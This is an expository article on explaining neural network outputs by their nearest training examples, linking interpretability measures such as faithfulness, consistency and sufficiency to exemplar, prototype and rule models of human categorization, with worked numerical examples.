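# Nearest training examples as explanations of neural network decisions

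## What it means to explain a decision by its nearest training examples

One common way to explain a neural network's output is to show the training examples that most resemble the input. This is called "explanation by example" or "case-based explanation". It puts the new case beside old cases with known labels, so that whoever checks the output can judge how similar they are. Other methods highlight the parts of the input that mattered, such as words or pixels.

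The user study *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) pairs a handwritten digit that a network misread with its three nearest training images, which serve as the explanation. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) describe a network that reads a "6" as a "0". The nearest training images look like sixes but are labeled "0", and Keane and Kenny conclude that the network erred because the new image looks like them. This persuasive account combines three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false: that the nearby images are labeled "0", that the network compared the new image with them, and that it would have read a "6" if it had not been trained on them.

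The idea dates from 1999, when Rich Caruana and colleagues at UCLA published *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods*. Their network predicted deaths from pneumonia. For a new patient, they measured the distance between the network's hidden-layer activity and its activity for every training patient, and offered the closest patients as explanatory cases. The network itself did not make its predictions by comparing patients. Keane and Kenny note that the paper gives no detailed results and no user trials. A Korean group proposed a similar method that year, using distances between weighted input features instead of hidden activity, but later writers mostly credit Caruana. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) illustrates the approach with a tumour that a model classifies as malignant because to the model it looks a lot like certain other tumours. *Deep k-Nearest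 Neighbors* (2018) extends the search to every layer of a network.

### Layers, distances and training

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights (the network's parameters), and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer computes for an input is that layer's representation of the input. The last layer produces a score for each possible label.

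Training usually starts from random parameters and proceeds by gradient descent. The training program measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats with another batch. After training, the network keeps its parameters and no longer uses the examples. Generalization is the network's success on inputs it was not trained on.

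Finding the nearest examples requires choosing a layer and a distance measure. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, the square root of their summed squared differences. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The two measures can rank examples differently. Suppose an input has the representation (1, 1) and two training examples are at (1, 0) and (3, 3). By Euclidean distance, (1, 0) is closer (1, compared with about 2.8). By cosine distance, (3, 3) is closer (0, compared with about 0.29) because it points in the same direction as the input. Two engineers could therefore correctly report different neighbours for the same output.

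A k-nearest-neighbours (k-NN) classifier stores the training set, finds the k examples closest to a new input, and outputs their most common label.

### Three claims and what would refute them

Someone who explains a network's decision by its nearest training examples may be making any of three claims. The agreement claim is that the examples' labels match the network's output. The process claim is that the network reaches its output by comparing the input with stored examples. The causal claim is that the output would have been different if those examples had been left out of training.

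Testing whether the nearest neighbour's label agrees with the network's output requires only the trained network and its training data. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, count the test inputs for which the two match. A mismatch refutes the claim for that input, and a low fraction of matches refutes it for the network as a whole, given the layer and distance chosen. Dodge (2022), in *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, describes mismatches in an earlier study of a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each explanation stated how many people in the training set were identical to the defendant and how many of them reoffended, for instance six out of ten. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical people had the label that the explanation was supposed to support.

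The process claim is true of k-NN by construction. Dodge argues that case-based explanation is sound only for k-NN and similar classifiers, and that elsewhere it leads people to assume a structure that the classifier does not have. Taken literally, the process claim is false for an ordinary network, which stores parameters and no list of examples. A looser version could still be true if training has encoded the examples in the parameters so that the network behaves as if it made comparisons. One test is an input that resembles class A in nearly every respect but has the single feature that defines class B. If overall similarity determines the output, the network should output A, so an output of B counts against the claim. A defender can reply that the proper distance gives that one feature enormous weight. But if the distance can be whatever fits the network's behaviour, no observation could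 count against the claim.

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, avoid the difficulty by changing the classifier. They feed representations from a trained network's next-to-last layer to k-NN or another classic model, which makes the prediction. With k-NN, the neighbours shown are the ones that produced the label. Su and colleagues state that these explanations are faithful to the wrapper and not to the original network, whose predictions can differ.

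Refuting the causal claim takes more work, because it requires deleting the shown examples, retraining, and checking whether the output stays the same. Yadav and Chaudhuri call this the counterfactual question. A changed output is weaker evidence for the claim than it may seem, because retraining from a new random start can change some outputs even when nothing is deleted. The causal claim also does not follow from the process claim. In a crowded region of the data, deleting all k neighbours that a k-NN classifier used will often leave its output unchanged, because the next k have the same label.

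### Six points on a line

A small example shows how the claims differ. Six training points lie on a line, with −4, −3 and −1 in class A and 1, 3 and 4 in class B. A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary midway between the closest pair of points from opposite classes, here −1 and 1, and scales its score f so that those two points score −1 and +1. Here f(x) = x, and a positive score means class B, so a test point at 3.5 scores 3.5 and gets the label B.

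The two nearest neighbours of 3.5 are 3 and 4. Both belong to class B, and an explainer that showed them would look reasonable. The table shows the result of deleting various points and refitting the classifier, with the label from a k-NN classifier (k = 3) for comparison.

| Deleted points | Points that fix the boundary | Score function | Score at 3.5 | Label from 3-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 and 1 | x | 3.5 | B |
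| 3 and 4 | −1 and 1 | x | 3.5 | A |
| 1 | −1 and 3 | (x − 1)/2 | 1.25 | B |
| −1 | −3 and 1 | (x + 1)/2 | 2.25 | B |

Both neighbours agree with the decision, but deleting them does not change the score. Deleting the training example 1, which is five times as far away, cuts the score by almost two thirds. Deleting −1 cuts it by more than a third, but a display of supporting examples would never include −1 because it belongs to the other class.

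On the full data, 3-NN and the maximum-margin classifier give the same label everywhere on the line except at the boundary, so comparing their labels could not tell them apart. But as the 3-NN column shows, removing 3 and 4 switches the 3-NN label to A, because the three nearest points are then 1, −1 and −3.

The deletions change the maximum-margin score but never the label. The point 3.5 stays in class B under any deletion that leaves at least one point in each class, so a causal claim has to specify whether "the output" means the label or the score. Most classifying networks also end in a linear score, computed from a representation, but gradient descent with the usual measures of error gives distant examples a small influence, while the maximum-margin classifier gives them none. In a real network the neighbours will probably matter somewhat, but how much has to be determined by experiment.

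### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual terms for this gap. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. The neighbours 3 and 4 are a plausible explanation of why 3.5 was classified as B, but not a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation.

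Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who could tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. This is a problem for nearest neighbours, whose appeal depends on people seeing a resemblance. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that looked better and make better decisions, without learning anything about how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, meaning help with the user's goal, as a third quality of explanations.

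There is some evidence that methods that choose training examples more similar to the input can be less faithful to the model's decision. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, compared four methods of choosing training examples. They scored relevance, the similarity of the chosen examples to the input, and correctness, for which they planted labelling rules in a set of text messages (all French messages are spam, for instance) and measured what share of the chosen examples fell under the rule. The method with the highest relevance, between 0.68 and 0.76, had the lowest correctness, between 0.2 and 0.3. Influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, scored about 0.5 on relevance and around 0.8 on correctness. The contrast is only suggestive,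 because relevance was scored on photographs of dogs and fish and correctness on text. Nematov and colleagues explain the low correctness by the fact that the high-relevance method screens out training examples on which the model has a large error, which examples that follow or break a planted rule often are.

Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on what someone takes it to claim. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and traces such disagreements partly to different assumptions behind the measures about what the explanation claims. The paper covers explanations by input features, but the same problem arises with training examples. The points 3 and 4 are an accurate explanation if taken to report agreement, but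 a false one if taken to report causes.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more practical criterion, developed for language models that explain their own answers. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. In the example with six points, an observer who sees only 3 and 4 will correctly guess B for an input of 3.2 but has little basis for guessing the label of −0.5. If the observer instead sees −1 and 1, and knows how the classifier places its boundary, they can predict the label of every input on the line.

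### Consistency and sufficiency

Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading faithfulness instead of asking for a yes or no, since any explanation simplifies and a counterexample nearly always exists. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two graded measures that apply to nearest neighbours. Write e(x) for the explanation of input x, and let x′ be another input drawn at random from those that the classifier meets in use. Then:

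consistency at x = Pr[ label(x′) = label(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) ]

sufficiency at x = Pr[ label(x′) = label(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ ]

Here "label" means the classifier's output. Averaging over x gives a score for the whole system. Suppose a classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency measures whether other pictures given that explanation are also labelled "savannah". Sufficiency measures the same for all pictures containing a zebra, whatever explanation the system gave for them.

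When the explanation is a single nearest neighbour p, consistency is the chance that inputs sharing p also share an output. Sufficiency depends on when p "applies" to an input, which Dasgupta and colleagues define in two ways. In the first, p applies to any input whose nearest stored example is p, and checking this requires the whole stored set. In the second, p applies to every input within a fixed radius of p, which is easier to check.

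On the six points, every input nearest to a given training point falls on the same side of zero as that point, so the maximum-margin classifier has a consistency of 1 throughout. With a radius of 1.5, the point 1 applies to every input between −0.5 and 2.5, and the classifier labels those below zero A. If inputs are spread evenly over that range, sufficiency for an input that the point 1 explains is 2.5/3, or about 0.83. If no inputs fall between −0.5 and 0, sufficiency is 1. Dasgupta and colleagues stress this dependence on the data, because an explainer that is faithful for one population of inputs may not be faithful for another.

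The perfect consistency score covers inputs near 3 and 4, the points whose deletion changed nothing. Neither measure involves retraining, so neither provides evidence about the causal claim. Neither uses the neighbour's training label, so a region where the network always outputs B would score 1 even if the neighbour's label were A. Both measure whether an explanation picks out a set of inputs for which the network gives the same output.

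Estimating them is hard when explanations seldom repeat, because the estimator compares inputs that share an explanation, and an input with a unique explanation adds nothing to the score. Two different inputs will rarely have the same three nearest neighbours among tens of thousands of images. Dasgupta and colleagues tried k-NN as both classifier and explainer, where consistency is 1 by definition, and found that a larger k or a larger training set required more test inputs before the estimate came near 1. They also prove that if all the explanations in any sample differ, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with a consistency of 1 from one with a consistency of 0.5.

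## Exemplar, prototype and rule models of human categorization

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people categorize new things by comparing them with remembered cases. The same question arises about neural networks and their training examples. Both sides wrote their accounts as formulas and fitted them to people's responses, and the results show how hard it is to infer a process from the labels it produces.

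The older, classical view in philosophy defines each category by a list of conditions that all its members meet and nothing else does, so membership doesn't depend on comparison with other members. A closed figure with three straight sides is a triangle, however little it resembles other triangles. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, trace the move away from this view to Wittgenstein, who observed that card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses overlap in many ways but have no obvious feature in common.

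In 1968 Posner and Keele taught people to sort dot patterns that were distortions of a few originals. Participants never saw the originals during training, but later sorted them about as well as the patterns they had studied. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues then found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. *RUBubbles as a novel tool to study categorization learning* recounts that this work began with colours, where the best examples are similar across languages. People also usually learn the most representative members of a category first.

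Prototype models account for these findings with one summary per category, such as the average of its members. A new item goes into the category whose summary it most resembles.

### The generalized context model

Medin and Schaffer's 1978 context model assumes that people store every training item with its label, rather than a summary of each category. The probability that they assign a new item to a category depends on its total similarity to the items stored there. Each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.4, a stored item that matches on every feature contributes 1 and one that differs on two features contributes 0.16, so one exact match counts for more than six of these partial matches.

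Robert Nosofsky extended the model in 1986 to features that vary continuously, such as size or angle. His generalized context model is now the best-known exemplar model, and researchers have since fitted it to a language model's responses too. It computes a distance, turns the distance into a similarity, and turns the similarities into a probability:

distance: d(x, y) = ( Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^r )^(1/r)

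similarity: s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y))

choice: P(A | x) = S_A(x) / [ S_A(x) + S_B(x) ]

Here S_A(x) is the sum of s(x, a) over all stored members a of category A, and S_B(x) is the same for B. The weights wᵢ sum to 1 and represent how much attention a person pays to each feature. With r = 1, the distance is the weighted sum of the feature differences, and with r = 2 and equal weights, it is Euclidean apart from a constant factor. The sensitivity c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. The exponential comes from Roger Shepard, who found in many data sets that the tendency of people and animals to extend a learned response to new stimuli falls roughly exponentially with distance. For yes-or-no features with r = 1, the formula reduces to the context model, because a mismatch on feature i multiplies similarity by exp(−c·wᵢ).

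Suppose items vary on a single feature, category A has members at 1, 2 and 9, and category B has members at 5, 6 and 7. A test item is at 8.5. The prototypes are the category averages, 4 for A and 6 for B. The test item is 4.5 from A's prototype and 2.5 from B's, so the prototype model assigns it to B. The exemplar model instead uses the test item's similarity to each of the six members.

| Stored item | Category | Distance from 8.5 | Similarity, c = 1 | Similarity, c = 0.2 |
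|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7.5 | 0.001 | 0.223 |
| 2 | A | 6.5 | 0.002 | 0.273 |
| 9 | A | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.905 |
| 5 | B | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| 6 | B | 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.607 |
| 7 | B | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.741 |

With c = 1, the sums are 0.609 for A and 0.335 for B, so the probability of A is about 0.64. Nearly all of A's total comes from the item at 9. With c = 0.2, the similarity curve is broader and the sums are 1.400 and 1.844. The probability of A drops to about 0.43, so the answer becomes B, as in the prototype model. The answer switches at a c of roughly 0.58.

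The generalized context model classifies an input by comparing it with stored cases, so it is accurate to explain its decisions as comparisons with examples. But with the sensitivity parameter c set to 0.2, the model favours category B for an item whose nearest neighbour belongs to category A. Citing only the nearest neighbour can therefore be misleading, even for a system that works entirely by comparison.

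The attention weights have an even larger effect. For example, suppose items have four yes-or-no features and the model stores one member of A (1111) and one of B (0000). The test item 0111 matches A's member on every feature except the first. With c = 8, the probability of A is 0.98 if the weights are equal, but 0.0003 if all the weight is on the first feature. The stored cases are the same, but the second setting produces rule-based generalization, in which one feature alone determines the category. An exemplar model can therefore imitate a simple rule, and evidence against the exemplar model has to come from sets of responses that no single setting of the weights fits.

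### Nine items and thirty data sets

Much of the early evidence for exemplar models came from one set of nine training items, known as the 5-4 structure. Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The usual prototypes are 1111 and 0000.

The two models make opposite predictions about which of the first two members of A is easier. The item 1110 shares three features with A's prototype and 1010 shares only two, so the prototype model predicts that people will find 1110 easier. But 1010 is one feature away from two other members of A and at least two away from every member of B, while 1110 is one feature away from two members of B and only one other member of A. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.4, the prototype model gives a 0.86 chance of sorting 1110 correctly and 0.50 for 1010, while the exemplar model gives 0.68 for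 1110 and 0.78 for 1010. Medin and Schaffer's participants did better on 1010, and later experiments repeatedly found that exemplar models fitted responses better.

Smith and Minda reanalysed 30 data sets from this structure in 2000 and were not convinced by the case for exemplar models. The categories are small and have little structure, which may lead people to memorize them. They are also very hard to learn. In an earlier experiment cited by Zubek and Kuncheva, only 36 of 96 participants got through the nine items without an error in 32 attempts. Smith and Minda found that exemplar models fitted better only because they reproduced people's higher accuracy on the training items. Other models did equally well once they had some way to store those items. The advantage of 1010 over 1110 also did not hold up across the 30 data sets.

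Two years earlier, the same pair had followed learning from its early stages. The exemplar model fitted best almost from the start when categories were small and poorly separated, but when they were larger and better separated, the prototype model fitted much better at first and gradually lost its advantage. This suggests that people begin with a summary and come to remember individual items as they see them repeatedly.

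Nosofsky and Zaki replied in 2002 that this comparison did not separate what people store from how consistently they respond. Someone who judges A slightly more likely than B may choose A every time, instead of only slightly more often than B. To allow for this, the exemplar model can raise each summed similarity to a power γ before taking the ratio. With γ = 3, the 0.64 in the example above becomes 0.86. Nosofsky and Zaki reported that, with this addition, the exemplar model accounted for Smith and Minda's results and predicted responses to new items better than the prototype models did.

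Nosofsky made a similar reply to claims that people have separate memory systems for categories and for individual items. Patients with amnesia can often learn categories normally despite recognizing old items poorly, which seems to support a separate category memory. Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* instead bases both classification and recognition on the same stored exemplars. Classification depends on category A's share of the summed similarity, and recognition depends on the total. Poor memory, represented by a lower c, reduces the difference in total similarity between old and new items, but may leave the same category with the larger share. In 2000, Nosofsky and Johansen extended this defence to other findings that psychologists had attributed to multiple systems, arguing that similarity changes with attention and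 sensitivity.

The defence is coherent, but each added degree of freedom makes the exemplar model harder to refute. Modellers often refit the parameters to each data set, so a good fit to one may be only weak evidence that the model would have predicted the next.

Murphy (2016), in *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, raised a different objection. He accepted that exemplars matter in category-learning experiments and in some judgements, but argued that nobody had worked out an exemplar account of many other facts about concepts. Metapsychology's review of his earlier book, *The Big Book of Concepts*, lists some of these: how infants learn concepts, how people extend a fact about some members of a category to the rest, and why people prefer a middle level of naming ("dog" over "animal" or "poodle"). Everyday categories have many members and a rich structure, and people learn them more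 easily than contrived laboratory ones. The 5-4 results are therefore limited as evidence about ordinary concepts, though they are still evidence about small, difficult sets.

### One experiment in detail

Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, designed an experiment to encourage both kinds of representation. Participants learned two species of cartoon animal, "Febbles" and "Badoons", that varied on eight two-valued features, such as a long or short neck. Each species had four training examples, each differing from the species' prototype on two features.

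| Item | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 11111111 | 00000000 |
| Training example 1 | 11111100 | 00000011 |
| Training example 2 | 01110111 | 10001000 |
| Training example 3 | 10101111 | 01010000 |
| Training example 4 | 11011011 | 00100100 |

Every training example differs in four features from each of the other three in its category, and also from three in the opposite category. A learner who ignored the labels could not find the two categories by grouping similar animals.

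The design distinguishes the models by testing new items that are equally far from a prototype. The animals 01111100 and 00011111 both differ from A's prototype on three features. If similarity is multiplied by 0.4 for each mismatch, the prototype model with equal attention to all features gives each animal a 0.86 chance of the label A. The exemplar model gives the first animal 0.78 and the second 0.68, because the first is one feature away from a training example and the second is at least three away from all of them.

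The structure also shows why good performance on an unseen prototype does not prove that the learner stored it. Category A's prototype differs from each of the category's four training examples in two features. With the same value of 0.4, the exemplar model gives the prototype a 0.98 chance of being labeled correctly, compared with 0.93 for a training example. Posner and Keele's result is therefore compatible with both exemplar and prototype models.

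Bowman and colleagues recruited 40 people and analysed data from 29. Participants watched labelled animals without responding, then took a test without feedback, and repeated this cycle four times before a longer final test. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the prototype. During learning, participants scored 83% on training examples but 77% on new animals at the same distance from the prototype, a difference that the prototype model does not predict. On the final test, they were not significantly more accurate on training examples than on new animals.

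In the first half of learning, the prototype and exemplar models fitted about equally well for 66% of participants. The prototype model fitted better for 56% in the second half and for 66% in the final test. With Smith and Minda's larger categories, participants had shifted the other way, from prototypes towards exemplars. Bowman and colleagues suggest that memories of individual animals may have weakened because the Oregon participants saw no labelled animals between the last interim test and the final one.

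### Rules, exceptions and mixtures

Some models combine rules with memory. In the rule-plus-exception model that Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley proposed in 1994, learners first try a simple rule, then memorize the items that break it. For the 5-4 structure, the rule "1 on the first feature means A" sorts seven of the nine items correctly. A learner who also remembers that 0111 is an A and 1100 is a B makes no errors. Citing similar cases would explain this learner's decisions on the two exceptions but misdescribe the other seven, which follow the rule.

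Other models run separate systems side by side. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes one such model, COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems". Its verbal system looks for rules that a person can put into words, usually about one feature. Its implicit system slowly links regions of the space of possible stimuli to responses, and takes over when no easy rule exists.

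Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Casale and colleagues tested the two systems with lines that varied in length and steepness. After training, participants saw lines from a new region of the space, though the same boundary separated the categories. Only people who had learned a task with an easily stated rule carried it over to the new region.

Successful transfer alone doesn't show that people used a rule. The generalized context model uses a ratio of similarities, which can strongly favour one category even when every similarity is tiny. In the example with members at 1, 2 and 9, c = 1 gives the same 0.83 probability of A for every item from 9 upwards. The failure to transfer is harder for that model to explain, since the old exemplars should still have favoured one category. The contrast between the two tasks is therefore better evidence for two systems than either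 result alone, although some psychologists still doubt that a separate rule system exists.

### Barsalou's indistinguishability argument

Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1990 that behaviour cannot settle in general whether people store exemplars or abstractions. His argument runs as follows:

1. A theory of categorization has two parts, a representation (what people store) and a process that operates on it. Behaviour reflects only the combination.
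2. Someone who stores exemplars can compute any summary of them when a decision is needed, so an exemplar theory can reproduce the effects of abstraction.
3. An abstraction can contain much more than an average. It can record how often each feature occurs, how much it varies and which features occur together, and so preserve the details that seemed to require exemplars.
4. If two representations contain the same relevant information, a suitable process can produce the same responses from either.
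5. For any exemplar theory there is therefore an abstraction theory that predicts the same behaviour, and vice versa.

A learner that compares a test item with every stored item can give the same answers as one that keeps only the total of those items. Let the similarity of two items be their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching features. For stored items (1, 0) and (3, 2) and a test item (2, 1), the similarities are 2 and 8, which add up to 10. The total of the stored items is (4, 2), and its dot product with the test item is also 10, because 2×4 + 1×2 = 10. The two learners would agree on every test item, so their answers can't show which one compares individual cases. If similarity is the square of the dot product, the second learner needs a table of how features occur together. More complex similarity functions require correspondingly richer tables.

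Step 3 is the most contestable because an abstraction that records every combination of features is barely an abstraction, and most prototype theorists meant something far simpler. Models with fixed formulas still make different predictions, as the 5-4 structure shows, so experiments can reject particular models. Response times and memory limits might also favour one theory, but only with further assumptions about the mental process. The argument is strongest against inferring from an exemplar model's superior fit that people retrieve stored cases.

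Taylor and colleagues began an adversarial collaboration to decide whether people generalize from summaries formed in advance or on the spot from separate memories. They concluded that both probably occur, and warned against equating successful generalization with any one mechanism.

### Looking for the representation in the brain

Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain’s Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, tried to solve this problem with brain scans. Twenty people learned the 5-4 structure with feedback, then sorted the nine training items and seven new ones in a scanner. The two models fitted their responses almost equally well, and one model was clearly better than the other for only one participant.

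Mack and colleagues therefore compared the models on an internal quantity, the test item's summed similarity to everything the model stores for both categories. This sum can differ between models even when their responses agree. In the one-feature example with c = 1, the exemplar model gives a total of 0.94 for the item at 8.5 and 0.74 for an item at 4. The prototype model gives 0.09 for the item at 8.5. It gives 1.14 for the item at 4 because 4 is exactly A's average, although no member of A is near it.

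They trained a program to predict each model's total from patterns of brain activity, and measured how much information its predictions shared with the true values. The program predicted the exemplar totals better, with an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the prototype totals. Brain activity matched the exemplar model more closely in thirteen participants, the prototype model more closely in one, and both equally in six. In simulated brain data, the method identified the correct model, including when that was the simpler prototype model.

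This is good evidence for the exemplar model over that prototype model in that task. But the task used the 5-4 structure, which Smith and Minda had criticized for encouraging memorization. Barsalou's argument still partly applies, since a richer abstraction could produce the same totals. Mack and colleagues acknowledged that one study could not resolve the dispute, and that the prototype model was not completely inconsistent with the brain data.

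Bowman and Zeithamova had found the reverse in an earlier study, with prototype signals but no reliable exemplar signals. Both appeared in the 2020 experiment. During learning, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the front of the brain) and the front of the hippocampus, a memory structure, followed the prototype model's totals. Activity in the inferior frontal gyrus and the lateral parietal cortex, both on the brain's outer surface, followed the exemplar model's totals. By the final test, only the prototype signals remained.

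The exemplar model did significantly better than the prototype model in the two exemplar regions, but the prototype model's advantage during learning in the two prototype regions was not significant. Those two regions may therefore contain a mixture of the two.

Later work supports the coexistence of prototype and exemplar representations more than it supports this assignment to brain areas. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (2022) found both kinds within the same individuals, but located prototypes mainly in visual and parietal areas and gave a high probability that the hippocampus and ventromedial prefrontal cortex contained none. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, a 2026 study of autistic adolescents, found four clusters of prototype-related activity across the whole brain, in occipital, parietal and frontal areas, and one exemplar-related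 cluster in a visual area. Differences in tasks and participants may account for some of the disagreement.

### Prototypes and exemplars as density estimates

The two models can be seen as answers to one statistical problem. In *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995), Ashby and Alfonso-Reese treated learning a category as estimating its probability density, meaning how likely its members are to have each combination of features. Someone who knew the densities and how common each category was could calculate the probability that any item belongs to A, but a learner has to estimate both from examples.

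The exemplar model's choice rule follows from one such estimate. Place a small hump of the same shape over every stored item and average the humps within each category:

estimated density of A at x = S_A(x) / (n_A · Z)

Here n_A is the number of stored members of A, and Z is a constant that makes the area under each hump equal to 1. If N is the total number of stored items, A's estimated frequency is n_A/N. Multiplying A's density by this frequency cancels n_A and leaves S_A(x)/(N·Z). The same calculation for B gives S_B(x)/(N·Z), so the probability of A is S_A(x)/(S_A(x) + S_B(x)), which is the generalized context model's rule. Statisticians call a density estimated this way a kernel density estimate, and they call the hump the kernel.

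The prototype model instead assumes that each category has a single hump of known shape, and estimates only its centre. If that assumption is right, the model works well with few examples. A kernel estimate assumes much less and can approach almost any density as examples accumulate, if its humps narrow at a suitable rate, but it is unreliable when examples are scarce. In the one-feature example, the member of A at 9 could be a fluke or the first sign of a second cluster. Six items are too few to tell which, and the models make different assumptions about it.

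Zubek and Kuncheva point out that, technically, the models differ only in how many points represent a category. Many models fall in between, such as those that store one average for each cluster of similar items. Machine learning also has methods for choosing which examples a nearest-neighbour classifier should keep. Condensing keeps enough examples to classify the whole training set correctly, and tends to retain those near a boundary. Editing deletes examples that their own neighbours would misclassify, so it tends to retain typical ones. With one neighbour, condensing must keep the A at 9 and editing removes it, so an item at 8.5 is labelled A after condensing and B after editing.

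A further link is to kernel methods, a family of machine-learning techniques whose output is a weighted sum of similarities to training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · s(x, xᵢ)

In the basic generalized context model, each category's members have a weight of 1 in that category's total, and all other examples have a weight of 0. ALCOVE, a neural-network version that John Kruschke published in 1992, learns these weights from errors, which makes it a form of kernel logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Under some conditions, a trained network's output can also be written as a sum over its training examples.

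Learned weights can undo the effect of similarity. Suppose that two training examples have a similarity of 0.99 to each other and 1 to themselves, but should produce outputs of +1 and −1. The only weights that achieve this are 100 and −100. With no limit on its weights, a system can fit any labels, including mistaken ones, and may then do badly on new items. Kernel methods usually prevent this with regularization, a penalty on large weights that allows some errors on the training examples in return for a smoother function. Even with moderate weights, the example most similar to an input may contribute less to the output than a much less similar one, because each example contributes its similarity multiplied by its weight.

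## Tests of whether networks generalize by similarity or by rule

Psychologists distinguished exemplar models from rule models by teaching people a few labelled items and then showing them a new item for which the models predicted different labels. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Ishita Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapted this method to machine learning. The test requires control over a network's training data, but no access to its internals.

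### Daxes and feps

Each object in the test has a colour and a shape. Green objects are "daxes" and purple ones are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner sees no green circles in training and then has to name one.

| Condition | Daxes in training | Feps in training | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond | purple circle | either | either |
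| Zero-shot | green diamond | purple diamond | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond | purple circle, purple diamond | dax | either |

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the learner's answer shows only which feature it picks up more easily. Most people would probably go by shape and say "fep". Dasgupta and colleagues call this preference "feature-level bias" and measure it as the difference between accuracy and 50%.

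The zero-shot condition doesn't separate rule-based from similarity-based learners either. A green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep, so both kinds of learner would answer "dax".

Partial exposure adds a purple circle to the zero-shot training set. Feps now come in both shapes, so a rule learner concludes that shape is irrelevant and says "dax". An exemplar learner is torn, because the green circle shares one feature with the green diamond and one with the purple circle. The score is the accuracy lost by adding the purple circle:

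exemplar score = zero-shot accuracy − partial-exposure accuracy

A score of zero indicates a rule learner. Starting from zero-shot accuracy allows for learners that cannot cope with an unfamiliar shape at all.

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked the score on points in a plane, with one coordinate per feature. Logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, scored zero. Gaussian processes, which predict from an input's similarity to the training points, scored high, and higher when similarity fell off faster with distance. Neural networks scored in between, and wider ones scored higher than a network with two hidden units.

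Dasgupta and colleagues also tested logistic regression with one extra input, the product of the two coordinates. Adding this input raised the model's score well above zero. A penalty on large weights lowered the score, and a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero eliminated it. The model stores only a few weights and no training points, yet without a penalty it behaves like an exemplar learner.

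### Many features or many cases

The score therefore can't show whether a learner stores cases. The table below shows this for four simple learners, each trained on one object of every kind listed above. The first exemplar learner multiplies similarity by 0.1 for each mismatch. The second attends only to colour, so a colour mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.01 and a shape mismatch has no effect.

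| Learner | Keeps the training cases? | Zero-shot | Partial exposure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule using colour alone | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule using every feature that varied in training | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exemplar model, equal attention | Yes | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Exemplar model, attention on colour | Yes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The second learner gets the highest possible score without keeping any cases, while the fourth keeps every case and scores almost nothing. After partial exposure, the second learner's rule is "green diamonds are daxes and everything else is a fep", which fits all three training objects but gives the wrong answer for a green circle.

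A high score shows that the learner uses more features than it needs. This fits Dasgupta and colleagues' definition, in which exemplar-based generalization uses many or all of the features and rule-based generalization uses as few as possible, but it is weak evidence for the process claim. A low score is more useful to someone choosing an explanation, because it indicates that examples picked for their overall resemblance to the input may share the wrong features with it.

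### Film reviews and faces

Dasgupta and colleagues then applied the test to ordinary data, a set of film reviews. The defining feature was whether the review was positive or negative, and the irrelevant one was whether it contained the word "film". A small recurrent network classified 84% of the held-out reviews correctly when it had never seen the word. After partial exposure to the word, its accuracy fell to 30.1%, giving a score of 0.54.

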